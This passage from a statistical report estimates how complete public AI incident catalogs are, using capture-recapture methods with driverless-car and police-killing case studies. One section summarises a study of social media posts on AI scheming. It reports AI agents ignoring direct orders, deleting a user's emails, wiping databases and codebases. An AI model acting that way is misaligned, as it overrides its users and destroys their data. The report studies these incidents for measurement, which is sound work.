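Now suppose the researcher counts every matching entry, and the shared failures have more duplicates because they received more news coverage. If each of the 60 shared failures has two entries and each of the other 140 has one, then 120 of the 260 entries match. The estimate falls to 300 × 260 / 120, or 650.

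The AIID sometimes has the opposite problem, with several events in one entry. McGregor and colleagues introduced the term "variant" for an incident with the same causes and AI systems as a known incident and similar harms. If the AIID records a repeat failure as a variant, a researcher who compares only numbered incidents will conclude that the AIID missed it. Matching the repeat to the original incident would avoid that mistake but treat two events as one.

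Some cases have no obvious unit at all. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. This could be one incident or a separate incident for every family. Either choice can work in an overlap estimate, as long as the researcher applies it to both lists. (Deciding how finely to divide failure modes is harder still.)

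### Restricting both lists to a common scope

Before matching records, the researcher should restrict both lists to the same kinds of event, period and region. Suppose one catalog has 450 entries, including 150 controversies and warnings, and another has 320, including 120 from countries the first doesn't cover. They share 60 failures. The raw totals give an estimate of 450 × 320 / 60, or 2,400. Removing the entries that only one catalog could have contained leaves lists of 300 and 200, which give an estimate of 1,000. The first estimate doesn't describe any real population, because the two full lists drew on different ones.

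An incident belongs to the period if it happened then, regardless of when an editor added it. Both copies should date from the same day, long enough after the period for late reports to have arrived.

Filtering by region can hide overlap between the catalogs because they label their entries differently. Agarwal and Nene drew a sample of AIAAIC entries whose country was given as "Global". Filtering AIAAIC for the United States would remove those entries, even if the AIID's entries for the same events stayed in, so the shared failures would seem to be in only one catalog. Requiring working sources, as May and colleagues did, can have the same effect if only one catalog's link still works.

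It is safer to write down the criteria and apply them to the underlying news reports. If an entry dropped from one list matches an entry in the other, the researcher should keep both or drop both.

Sometimes few cases are left to match. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases in the AIID and three in AIM, but they don't say how many were in both. Chapman's formula gives a total of 6 if all three AIM cases are also in the AIID, 13 if only one is and 27 if none are. With lists this short, a couple of decisions about which records match determine the estimate.

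### The arithmetic of matching errors

Suppose a researcher recognizes only a share r of the true matches and makes no false ones. The overlap shrinks from m to r × m, so the estimate becomes:

n1 × n2 / (r × m) = N / r

If r is 0.8, the researcher finds 48 of the 60 shared failures in the worked example, and the estimate rises by a quarter, from 1,000 to 1,250.

False matches have the opposite effect. If the researcher finds all 60 true matches but also pairs 15 entries that describe different events, the overlap is 75 and the estimate drops to 800. When both errors occur, the result depends on r and on p, the share of the researcher's matches that are correct:

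estimate = N × p / r

| True matches found | False matches | Overlap counted | Estimated population | Joint coverage | Likelihood ratio for novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 1,000 | 44% | 1.79 |
| 48 | 0 | 48 | 1,250 | 36% | 1.57 |
| 60 | 15 | 75 | 800 | 53% | 2.13 |
| 48 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 44% | 1.79 |

In the last row, the estimate is right even though a fifth of the matches are wrong, because the errors cancel out. There is no reason to expect them to cancel out in practice.

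When judging whether a failure is new, it is safer to miss matches between catalogs than to make false ones. Missed matches make the catalogs look less complete than they are, so an empty search seems like weaker evidence of novelty than it is. False matches make a failure seem more likely to be new than the evidence warrants.

False matches are also easy to make. Lists of 300 and 200 entries have 60,000 possible pairs, so wrongly accepting one pair in 4,000 produces 15 false matches. The risk is greatest where many events resemble one another. May and colleagues acknowledge that some entries they deleted as duplicates may have been different events, and they give automated driving as an example. In their final dataset, 50 of the 132 incidents that involved safety but not security concerned Tesla's driver assistance systems, and crashes of this kind can look alike when the entries have few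 details.

The researcher can estimate r by asking two people to match the lists separately, which is itself a small capture-recapture study. Suppose one person finds 48 true matches, the other finds 45, and 36 matches are in both sets. The two-list estimate of the number of true matches is 48 × 45 / 36, or 60, so the first person's r is 48 / 60, or 0.8. This estimate is probably a little too high, since both people are likely to miss the same difficult matches.

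### How well software finds matches

Software can help with the 60,000 pairs. Russo and colleagues used three quarters of their AIID reports for training, an eighth for choosing settings and an eighth for testing how well programs ranked the matching incident. The best program put the right incident in its top three for 98.2 percent of the test reports, compared with 58.4 percent for the keyword method. Their average rankings imply that the best program put the right incident first about 94 or 95 percent of the time.

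They also tested how much training data the program needed. With 571 reports, it put the right incident in its top three 92.1 percent of the time. With 2,855, it did so 95.3 percent of the time, although the rate fell to 88.3 percent at a training size in between.

If a researcher accepted the top suggestion every time and r was 0.94, missed matches would make the population estimate only about 6 percent too high. But every report in the test belonged to an incident in the AIID, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the program would match a report that belonged to none. When two catalogs are compared, most entries in one may have no counterpart in the other, and a ranking program will still suggest a match for each. In the worked example, accepting the top suggestion for all 200 entries in the second list would give an overlap of 200 and an estimated population of 300, so the first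 catalog would appear to be complete.

A better approach is for the program to suggest ten candidates for each of the 200 entries and for a person to choose among them or reject them all. The person then has 2,000 pairs to check instead of 60,000. Including some entries known to have no match would show how often the person accepts a wrong candidate.

### A list built from social media posts

The AIID, AIAAIC and AIM all depend heavily on the news, so a list from another source would be a useful comparison. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) built one from posts on X. The paper looked for scheming, which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers didn't intend, and for related behavior such as ignoring direct instructions. In one case, an AI agent kept deleting a user's emails after repeated orders to stop.

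They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that contained certain keywords and either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 posts scored at least 5.

Many of these posts described the same event, and 112 of them concerned a single case of email deletion. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed duplicates in three stages:

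- Similar wording: software grouped posts whose summaries used similar words, which produced 809 groups.
- Same product and action: it then merged groups that named the same product and type of action, such as Claude deleting data, if they fell within 60 days of each other and had at least slightly similar wording. This left 690 groups.
- Review of larger groups: the last stage was a check of every group with three or more posts, for which the paper lists the language model Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool. It brought the total to 698 incidents.

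The review found some false matches. The software had put six posts about Claude deleting data in one group, although each described a different event, such as the loss of a mobile app's directory or of a user's Downloads folder. The software merged groups in pairs, so it could join one post to a second and the second to a third even when the first and third were months apart.

The review also seems to have separated some posts that describe the same incident. It split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, but according to the paper's descriptions, two of the posts concern the deletion of one production database, two concern the wiping of one codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of destructive actions by several AI agents. The review didn't cover groups of two posts, so some false matches may remain there.

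This list depends less on journalists than the main catalogs do, but it isn't fully independent of them. Some events become news after attracting attention on X, as an earlier Replit failure did, and some posts repeat what the press has already reported.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the AIID captured "only a small fraction" of their incidents, but they don't give a number. Dividing the number of their incidents that appear in the AIID by their total of 698 would give a direct estimate of the AIID's coverage.

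Even then, the two lists would need a common scope. The AIID requires an alleged harm or near-harm, whereas a post could qualify for the X collection by showing an AI system behaving deceptively, even if no one was hurt. Suppose 14 of the 698 incidents were in the AIID. It would cover 2 percent of the whole collection, but if only 140 of the incidents met its definition, it would cover 10 percent of those. The model that scored the posts also rated the harm in each one, so a researcher with the full data could make a first attempt at selecting the incidents that meet the AIID's definition without rereading every post.

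## Driverless car collisions: when newsworthy failures are caught and minor ones are not

The main catalogs depend on the news, so they probably record dramatic failures much more completely than minor ones. Measuring the difference requires a second list that includes failures no journalist would write about. California has such a list for driverless cars because its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes driverless cars as the only AI domain where regulators can see both how many failures occur and how much the cars are driven.

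### Monthly counts in the AIID and the DMV's list

Abraham and colleagues compared 75 driverless car incidents in the AIID from July 2014 to February 2025 with 793 collision reports from the DMV. In the period that both lists covered, January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID had 0 to 4 incidents a month and the DMV list had 0 to 22 collisions a month.

The correlation between the two counts was only 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Reporting delays don't appear to explain this, since shifting one series by up to six months in either direction never raised the correlation above 0.199. None of the correlations was statistically significant. The AIID's mean reporting delay was 170 days, although the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays implies a median of only about 17 days.

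They also used each list separately to assign every month to one of their six phases. The two assignments matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

The score is low partly because the AIID has so few incidents. It had none in 54 percent of the months, which put those months in the "No Evidenced Occurrence" phase. The DMV's list never produced that phase, so the two lists disagreed in all of those months. The exact percentages may be off, because the paper gives the length of the shared period as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74.

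The clearest example of the mismatch is Cruise, which suspended its driverless cars in October 2023 after one struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month to the DMV, and this fell to almost none. The AIID did not show this drop, and its count of driverless car incidents rose slightly over the next six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a spike in media coverage, though it was small enough to be chance.

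### What matching individual collisions would add

None of these figures measures coverage. Two lists could have identical monthly counts without sharing any collisions, if one recorded crashes in Arizona and the other in San Francisco. A low correlation doesn't prove that a catalog is biased, either. Suppose the DMV's counts averaged 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and the AIID contained a random 5 percent of those collisions. The correlation would be only about 0.34, because the AIID's small monthly counts would vary so much by chance.

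The totals set a rough upper limit on the AIID's coverage. If each AIID entry describes one collision, the database can include at most 75 of the 793 reported collisions, or about 9 percent. The true share must be lower, because many of the 75 incidents don't belong on the DMV's list. Some happened outside California. Some involved Teslas, which Abraham and colleagues don't consider autonomous because a human was supposed to be supervising them, and one concerned the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. Even at 9 percent coverage, finding no match in the AIID would give a likelihood ratio for novelty of only 1.1.

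To find the actual share, a researcher would have to look up each DMV collision in the AIID. This is manageable, since the California DMV (2026) had received 915 reports by January 9, 2026, and its website lists those since 2019 by company and date. The researcher could then see how coverage varies with severity, which monthly counts can't show, and calculate separate likelihood ratios for serious and minor collisions.

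The researcher could also look up the AIID's California collisions in the DMV's list. If one is missing, either the reporting rule did not cover it or the company failed to report it.

### Gaps in the mandatory list

The DMV's list is a much better standard than another news-based catalog, but it covers a narrow set of collisions. Until April 2026, the rule applied to companies testing driverless cars. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), vehicles with testing permits drove just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that driverless cars drove about 187 million miles nationwide in 2025. Matching the two lists perfectly would therefore measure the AIID's coverage of collisions for roughly 5 percent of the miles driverless cars drove in the US.

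The list would also include collisions that weren't AI failures. The rule covered any collision that caused damage, injury or death, regardless of fault, so a test car that another driver hit from behind at a red light would count. The rule left out near misses, some of which the AIID includes. Before comparing the two, a researcher would have to remove collisions that weren't the test car's fault from the collision list and near misses from the AIID.

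The rules changed on April 28, 2026. Under the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies must follow the federal order on crash reporting, and they have a separate duty for vehicles that have moved from testing to deployment. This widens the population but may drop some of the most minor collisions. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the federal order covers a crash only if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash had one of several consequences, such as an airbag deployment, a vehicle tow, a trip to hospital or specified property damage. A study that combined collisions from before and after the change would mix two target populations.

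Federal crash reports could serve as a national list. There were 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the same crash can appear more than once if several companies report it or one company files an update.

California has also changed how it collects data on failures that don't end in a collision. It used to require a report every time a test car left autonomous mode. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that these reports included routine and precautionary interventions and gave little insight into safety. The new rules replace them with reports of system failures that required a human to take over, and add reports of braking events and driverless vehicles that became stuck. These reports could eventually show how many of the failures that hurt nobody reach the public catalogs.

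The mandatory list still has a weakness, because companies report their own collisions. They face penalties for leaving collisions out, but any they do omit are more likely to be scrapes that nobody else saw than crashes that made the news. The list would then favor newsworthy collisions, as the AIID does, though to a much smaller degree.

### How unequal capture lowers the estimate

When two lists are both more likely to include the same failures, the two-list estimate is too low. Two news-based catalogs very likely have this problem. Mengesha and colleagues give a fatal driverless car collision under investigation by a regulator as an example of an incident with a high chance of inclusion. Their example of one with a low chance is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people in certain postcodes, when no victim can afford to sue and no journalist reports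 it.

To find the size of the error, give each failure its own capture probabilities, p1 for the first list and p2 for the second. The first list will contain about N × mean(p1) failures, and the second about N × mean(p2), where each mean is over the whole target population. If the lists are independent for any given failure, its chance of being in both is p1 × p2, so the expected overlap is N × mean(p1 × p2). Putting these three quantities into the two-list formula gives:

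estimate ≈ N × mean(p1) × mean(p2) / mean(p1 × p2)

The fraction equals 1 if every failure has the same p1, which is why equal capture in one list is enough. If failures with a high p1 also tend to have a high p2, the mean of the products is larger than the product of the means, and the estimate is too low. In terms of the covariance, which measures how far the two probabilities vary together, the estimate is:

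N / [1 + covariance(p1, p2) / (mean(p1) × mean(p2))]

Suppose there are 1,000 failures, of which 100 are newsworthy and 900 are minor. Each list has a 90 percent chance of including a newsworthy failure and a 5 percent chance of including a minor one. On average, the lists will look like this:

| | Newsworthy failures | Minor failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
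| In each list | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| In both lists | 81 | 2.25 | 83.25 |
| In at least one list | 99 | 87.75 | 186.75 |

The two-list estimate is 135 × 135 / 83.25, or about 219 failures. The lists contain about 187 different failures between them, so their joint coverage appears to be 85 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio for novelty of 6.8. But there are actually 1,000 failures, so the true joint coverage is 19 percent and the true ratio is 1.2. A team that was 50 percent sure a failure was new would become 87 percent sure after finding it in neither list, when it should be only 55 percent sure.

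The confidence interval does not reveal the underestimate. With an overlap of 83, the 95 percent interval for the population runs from about 205 to 244, far below 1,000.

A mandatory list would solve the problem if it were equally likely to include every failure. Suppose this second list has 90 percent of the newsworthy failures and 90 percent of the minor ones. It then contains 900 failures and shares 121.5 with the first list, so the estimate is 135 × 900 / 121.5, which gives the correct total of 1,000. The DMV's reports would therefore be very useful for checking the AIID, even though they miss some collisions.

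The estimate can also be too high. If the second list includes only 10 percent of the newsworthy failures but 50 percent of the minor ones, the estimate rises to about 1,970. A list of customer complaints might have this pattern if the worst cases went to court instead. An overestimate, whether from this pattern or from missed matches, is the safer mistake when judging novelty. However, an underestimate is more likely with AI catalogs that rely on the same press coverage.

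### Making separate estimates by severity

The usual remedy is to stratify, as Sekar and Deming did, by making a separate estimate for each group of similar failures. In the example, the estimates are 90 × 90 / 81 = 100 for newsworthy failures and 45 × 45 / 2.25 = 900 for minor ones, which add up to the correct total of 1,000.

In practice, the second estimate would be extremely uncertain. The lists would share 2.25 minor failures on average, but about one time in ten they would share none. If they share two, the 95 percent interval for the number of minor failures runs from about 290 to 2,900. This wide interval is still more useful than the precise but wrong unstratified estimate, because even its lower end is higher than that estimate for failures of both kinds.

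Severity is an obvious way to group collisions, but the severity ratings in existing data may not measure what the researcher needs. Abraham and colleagues used an AIID field in which 72 of the 75 driverless car incidents were rated negligible or minor. None was rated severe, although the incidents included the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of March 2018. The field seems to measure an incident's regulatory or social impact, including its importance for national security, rather than how badly anyone was hurt. Abraham and colleagues suggest using an established crash scale such as KABCO, which runs from property damage to death.

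Even a good severity scale wouldn't capture everything that makes a failure newsworthy. A driverless car that blocks a fire engine may attract far more coverage than one that breaks a cyclist's wrist. Suppose bystanders filmed 90 of the 900 minor failures in the example. Each list has a 40 percent chance of including any given filmed failure, but only about a 1 percent chance of including any given one of the other 810. Each list still contains 45 minor failures, but the expected overlap rises from 2.25 to 14.5. The estimate for minor failures falls from 900 to about 140, even though the researcher has correctly separated them from the newsworthy ones.

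A researcher could divide the failures further, by company, city or whether a video exists. Each division leaves fewer matches in each group, and some of the relevant differences won't appear in the records. Dividing the failures also doesn't remove direct dependence, where an entry in one list leads an editor to add the same failure to the other.

### Failures that cannot enter a public catalog

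Some failures have no chance of entering either list. Suppose a share q of the target population can become public, and that each list is equally likely to include any of these failures. If the capture probabilities for this group are a and b, the averages over the whole population are q × a and q × b, and the average product is q × a × b. The formula becomes:

N × (q × a) × (q × b) / (q × a × b) = N × q

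The estimate counts only the failures that could have become public. If 1,000 failures can become public, the estimate is 1,000 whether there are 5,000 failures in all or 50,000. Stratifying doesn't help, because a group with no recorded failures produces no estimate. A random audit could reach the failures that can't become public only if the auditor had access to the systems in which they occurred or to records of them.

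Companies probably know of more such failures than anyone else. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains why they are reluctant to record them. McGregor, who founded the AIID, had hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared system of incident data, but says that after eight years this hasn't happened as planned.

Liability law gives companies a reason not to document their AI failures, and that reason is strongest for the companies that understand their failures best. Someone who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and an incident record by definition describes one. If a company writes an honest account of what its AI system did and why, a court may later order it to give that account to the people suing it. McGregor sees this risk growing as courts apply product liability to software, and cites a March 2026 jury verdict that held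 Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

McGregor's argument is an informed judgment about incentives, with no estimate of how many failures go unrecorded for this reason. Companies may also stay silent to protect their reputations or because nobody noticed the failure. Still, the argument suggests that the missing failures differ from the recorded ones. A company can't easily hide a car crash on a public street, but it may be the only one that knows its hiring software wrongly rejected a group of applicants.

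Many companies keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without describing anything as a harm. So a failure may be well known inside a company and still have no chance of appearing in the AIID. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make products safer, but it would do little to make public catalogs more complete if the records stayed inside the company.

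Lawsuits also make some internal records public. Mengesha and colleagues note that the AIID's contributors submit legal filings as well as news articles. A failure with no chance of entering a catalog this year may therefore enter one later, after a victim sues. Victims are more likely to sue over a death or a large financial loss than over a minor error, so lawsuits probably add to the imbalance between serious and minor failures.

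California's collision rule shows that a government can make companies disclose even minor failures. McGregor doubts that such rules will spread quickly to other kinds of AI, because governments would be collecting evidence that increases the liability of powerful companies. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, which already have a tradition of data sharing. If they do, researchers may get a good second list of security failures well before they get one for discrimination or bad medical advice.

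Even when the law requires incident reports, researchers can't use them to check a public catalog without access to the regulators' files. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires providers of certain AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law on the most advanced AI models covers only a handful of developers and the most serious events, and it doesn't require public disclosure either.

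## Killings by US police: measuring how much list dependence matters

Dependence between two news-based catalogs probably makes the two-list estimate too low, but researchers also need to know how far off it could be. In 2015, two statisticians proposed a way to work this out while disputing a US government estimate of how many people the police had killed.

### The government's two lists

The Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Department of Justice, set up its Arrest-Related Deaths program in 2003 to record every death during an arrest. The program relied on coordinators in most states, and their methods varied. It evidently missed many police killings at first. When the Bureau began searching the web for cases itself, the number recorded rose from an average of 406 a year to 496 in 2009 and 689 in 2011.

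The Bureau asked RTI International, a research institute, to estimate how many. Banks, Couzens and colleagues (2015), in *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment*, compared the program's records with the FBI's Supplementary Homicide Reports, which police agencies submit voluntarily. They limited both lists to killings by state and local police in 2003–2009 and 2011. They couldn't match the lists by name, so a match had to involve the same police agency, year and sex. A computer program then compared dates, ages and race or ethnicity. When the right match was unclear, it picked one at random, favoring the most similar, or picked none. It repeated the process 1,000 times, with these average results:

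| | In FBI list | Not in FBI list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Arrest-Related Deaths | 1,681 | 1,939 | 3,620 |
| Not in Arrest-Related Deaths | 1,704 | 2,103 (estimated) | 3,807 |
| Total | 3,385 | 4,042 | 7,427 |

On these figures, the Arrest-Related Deaths program recorded 49 percent of police killings and the FBI recorded 46 percent, while 28 percent were in neither list. The simple formula gives 1,966 killings in neither list. The published figure of 2,103 is slightly higher because Banks and colleagues stratified the victims, for example by age and ethnicity.

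The total of 7,427 assumes that police agencies missing from both lists killed nobody. If they killed as many people as the agencies on the lists, the total is 9,937 and the program's coverage falls to 36 percent. Banks and colleagues considered this a worst case. Agencies on both lists averaged 5.2 killings and those on only one averaged 1.5, so agencies on neither probably had few.

The estimate also depends on which records count as matches. Only 1,112 of the 1,681 matches agreed on race or ethnicity, with dates within 30 days and ages within five years of each other. Counting only those would raise the simple estimate to about 11,000, but would probably discard many genuine matches.

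The Bureau had suspended data collection during the assessment. In June 2015 it began testing a new method of finding deaths in the news first and then asking police agencies and medical examiners about them.

### The case for dependence

Kristian Lum and Patrick Ball worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that estimates how many people have died in wars and under repressive governments. Ball and Lum (2015) replied to the assessment the day it came out, in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, calling its average of 928 killings a year a "bare minimum". In 26 states, the program relied solely on the media to find cases. A killing that attracted reporters, perhaps because the victim was well known, may also have been more likely to reach the FBI. Any source that fed both lists would also have increased the overlap between them.

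Banks and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that unequal chances of being listed could make coverage look too high, but expected direct influence between the lists to matter little, because an entry in one could make an entry in the other either more or less likely. That expectation was optimistic, because some state coordinators used the same reporting channels as the FBI. Banks, Couzens and Planty acknowledged in the Bureau's later summary, *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, that the lists therefore weren't independent.

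The size of the error hardly mattered to the Bureau, which wanted to know whether the program was a complete count. A program that covers at most 49 percent of killings clearly isn't. An upper limit can also be enough when judging novelty. If an empty search is weak evidence assuming independence, allowing for positive dependence can only make it weaker, but if the evidence looks strong, the size of the error matters.

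### A formula that allows for dependence

*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) adds one number to the two-list model, the odds ratio between the lists, θ (theta). The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. θ is the odds that a failure is in the first list if it is in the second, divided by the odds that it is in the first if it isn't in the second. It equals 1 when the lists are independent and is larger when they are positively dependent.

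In the worked example, 60 of the failures in the second list are also in the first and 140 aren't, so the odds are 60 / 140. Among the failures outside the second list, 240 are in the first and an unknown number, U, are in neither, so the odds are 240 / U. Therefore:

θ = (60 / 140) / (240 / U)

Rearranging gives a general formula for the number of missing failures:

missing failures = θ × (only in list 1) × (only in list 2) / (in both)

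In the example, this is θ × 240 × 140 / 60, or 560 × θ.

| θ | Missing failures | Total failures | Joint coverage | Likelihood ratio for novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 280 | 720 | 61% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 560 | 1,000 | 44% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1,120 | 1,560 | 28% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2,800 | 3,240 | 14% | 1.2 |

With a perfect search, the likelihood ratio is 1 plus the ratio of recorded failures to missing ones. Here that is 1 + 440 / (560 × θ), so doubling θ halves the second term.

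A θ below 1 means that failures in one list are less likely to be in the other. This can happen when the compilers concentrate on different regions or periods, or get their information from rival political parties. Lum and Ball say most of the dependence they have found in practice is positive.

The formula works whatever causes the dependence, including unequal capture. In the earlier example of newsworthy and minor failures, the two-list estimate implied that 32 failures were in neither list when the true number was 813, which corresponds to a θ of about 25.

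### Why two lists cannot reveal θ

Comparing two lists yields only three counts, but the model now has four unknowns: the population size, a capture probability for each list, and θ. If θ is 1, the lists in the worked example contain 30 and 20 percent of 1,000 failures. If θ is 5, they contain about 9 and 6 percent of 3,240. Both values of θ predict the same counts of 60, 240 and 140. Longer lists would make those three counts more reliable but would give no information about the fourth count, the number of failures missing from both lists.

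Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, argue that researchers have to justify their assumption about dependence using what they know about the data, and that they shouldn't publish an estimate if they can't justify any.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues use the example of civilians killed in the Kosovo war in 1999. An American Bar Association project and Human Rights Watch had each compiled a list of victims from interviews with refugees. The lists had 1,528 and 685 names, with 108 in common, which gives a two-list estimate of 9,691. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues thought independence was plausible because the projects covered similar areas and neither tried to include or exclude the other's witnesses. However, Human Rights Watch had chosen where to interview partly on the basis of reported abuses, so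 some positive dependence was possible. A θ of 1.25 would raise the estimate to 11,588, and a θ of 1.43, which is still fairly mild dependence, would raise it by about a third, to 12,942.

### Borrowing a range from other countries

Lum and Ball looked for evidence about θ outside the two US lists. Their organization had studied killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, using three to five lists for each country. Models for three or more lists can estimate the dependence between any two of them, though these models also require assumptions. Lum and Ball divided the data by region and period and estimated θ for every pair of lists. The share of pairs with a θ above 1 ranged from 68 percent in Syria to 93 percent in Kosovo.

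They then applied each value of θ to the Bureau's counts. The results centered on about 10,000 killings over the eight years, which raised the share missing from both lists from 28 to 47 percent. In a shorter account, *How many police homicides in the US?*, Ball and Lum single out Colombia as the closest comparison, because one of its lists came from the national police and another drew on the media and non-governmental groups. The middle half of the Colombian values of θ, from about 1.3 to 4.4 with a median of 2.4, gave totals from 7,931 to 13,965, with a median of 10,091.

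If the two US lists were failure catalogs, finding no match in either would give a likelihood ratio for novelty of 3.5 using the Bureau's total, or 2.1 using a total of 10,000. Over the middle half of the Colombian values, the ratio would range from 3.0 down to 1.6.

The weak point is the assumption that US lists depend on each other about as much as lists from countries in armed conflict. Lum and Ball found surprisingly similar patterns in all five countries, which supports the assumption somewhat, but none of the five closely resembles the United States in peacetime. Also, a quarter of the dependence values from Colombia would change the Bureau's estimate only slightly or would lower it. The evidence that the Bureau's estimate was too low is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

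Lum and Ball's total is so close to the Bureau's worst case of 9,937 only by coincidence. They adjusted for dependence between the lists, whereas the Bureau adjusted for police agencies that were in neither list. Both problems may exist, and making both adjustments in full would give about 13,400 killings, or nearly 1,700 a year.

### Later counts

No later count provides a clean test, because the years and definitions differ. The Guardian newspaper recorded 1,146 deaths in 2015. Its count included people struck by police vehicles and many who died in custody, but not suicides, according to *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017).

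The Bureau's redesigned program has a wider scope. Banks, Ruddle and colleagues estimated in *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Redesign Study, 2015–16* that about 1,900 people died during arrests in the year to May 2016, including suicides and accidents. In the three months they examined most closely, 64 percent of the deaths were homicides. If that share held all year, police killed about 1,200 people.

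Campaign Zero's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026), a volunteer-style count based on local news, puts killings by all means at 1,383 in 2024 and 1,314 in 2025. The Washington Post counted only shootings and recorded 1,175 in 2024, according to Creators' *Police Officer Involved Killings Show Modest Decline*. The different definitions probably explain most of the 2024 gap, since only 87 percent of Campaign Zero's 2025 deaths involved gunfire.

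All these figures are well above the Bureau's 928 a year and closer to Lum and Ball's average of 1,250. But police may have killed more people in the later years. In Campaign Zero's records, which begin in 2013, the annual rate stayed around 0.345 per 100,000 people until 2020. If the same rate applied in the Bureau's study years, when the US population averaged about 300 million, police killed roughly 8,300 people over the eight years. That total lies between the two estimates and implies a θ of about 1.5. This is only a rough check, but it suggests 13,400 is too high.

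The later counts also support one another less than they seem to. Feldman and colleagues cite earlier research that found nearly identical cases in the newspaper and volunteer databases for the same period, and all of them are likely to miss deaths that no journalist reported.

The redesigned program gives some idea of how many such deaths there are. It found 425 deaths from June to August 2015, including 48 that the media search had missed but police agencies and medical examiners reported. Banks and colleagues could find no media report for 34 of those 48 (8 percent of all 425 deaths), even when they knew what to look for. The share of AI failures with no media report is presumably much higher, since most are less conspicuous than a death.

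### When the total is stable but the likelihood ratio is not

Feldman and colleagues made a two-list estimate by comparing The Guardian's list with death certificates. They first removed 60 deaths that didn't fit the official definition of a killing by law enforcement. Of the remaining deaths, 599 were only in The Guardian's list, 36 were only in the official death statistics and 487 were in both. The formula gives 599 × 36 / 487, or 44 deaths in neither, for a total of 1,166.

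They then used Lum and Ball's method to see how much dependence could change the result. The adjusted total was 1,233, 6 percent higher, and they concluded that the estimate was robust. The calculation set the logarithm of θ to 0.93, which makes θ about 2.5.

Feldman and colleagues describe 0.93 as the highest correlation that Lum and Ball reported, but they seem to have misread the table, where 0.93 is the share of list pairs in Kosovo with positive dependence. A θ of 2.5 is close to the Colombian median, not a maximum. With a θ of 4.4, the total would be about 1,317.

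The estimated total is still fairly stable because the two lists together miss so few deaths, but the likelihood ratio for novelty is much less stable. If we again treat the lists as failure catalogs, an empty search would give a ratio of about 26 if they were independent, 11 with a θ of 2.5 and 7 with a θ of 4.4. A team that began 50 percent sure that a failure was new would end up 96, 92 or 87 percent sure. Researchers who find that dependence barely affects the population estimate should therefore check its effect on the likelihood ratio separately.

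### Choosing a range for AI catalogs

Calculating a result for several plausible values of θ is a form of sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a conclusion depends on an assumption. The values are hard to choose. The Colombian range of 1.3 to 4.4 would be hard to justify for AI catalogs, which cover failures from fatal crashes to billing errors and may have much stronger dependence.

California's driverless car collision reports could provide better evidence. A researcher could look up each reported collision in both the AIID and AIAAIC and count how many were in neither, which can't be counted from the catalogs alone. Suppose that, of 900 collisions, 10 were in both catalogs, 30 only in the AIID, 20 only in AIAAIC and 840 in neither. Then θ would be 10 × 840 / (30 × 20), or 14. Using that value for chatbots or hiring software would require an argument that news coverage of their failures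 is similarly uneven.

The range should also allow for chance. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) describes how to set limits on the odds ratio and calculate intervals that allow for both chance and dependence between the lists. In the worked example, allowing only for chance gave a range of about 400 to 780 missing failures. If θ could be anywhere from 1 to 2, the upper end roughly doubles to 1,560. The likelihood ratio could then be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1.

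For a single search, a team can again use mean coverage, now averaged over the values of θ it considers plausible. If θ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 5 in the worked example, mean coverage is 29 percent and the likelihood ratio is 1.4.

A team that can't assign probabilities to θ can work backwards from the decision it has to make. Suppose it is 50 percent sure that a failure is new before searching, and will announce the finding only if it is at least 60 percent sure afterward. It then needs a likelihood ratio of at least 1.5, so θ in the worked example can be no more than about 1.6. The team only has to judge whether θ is likely to be higher than that, and it probably is if the two catalogs rely on the same newspapers.

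## Aviation accidents: an estimate abandoned because the lists were not separate

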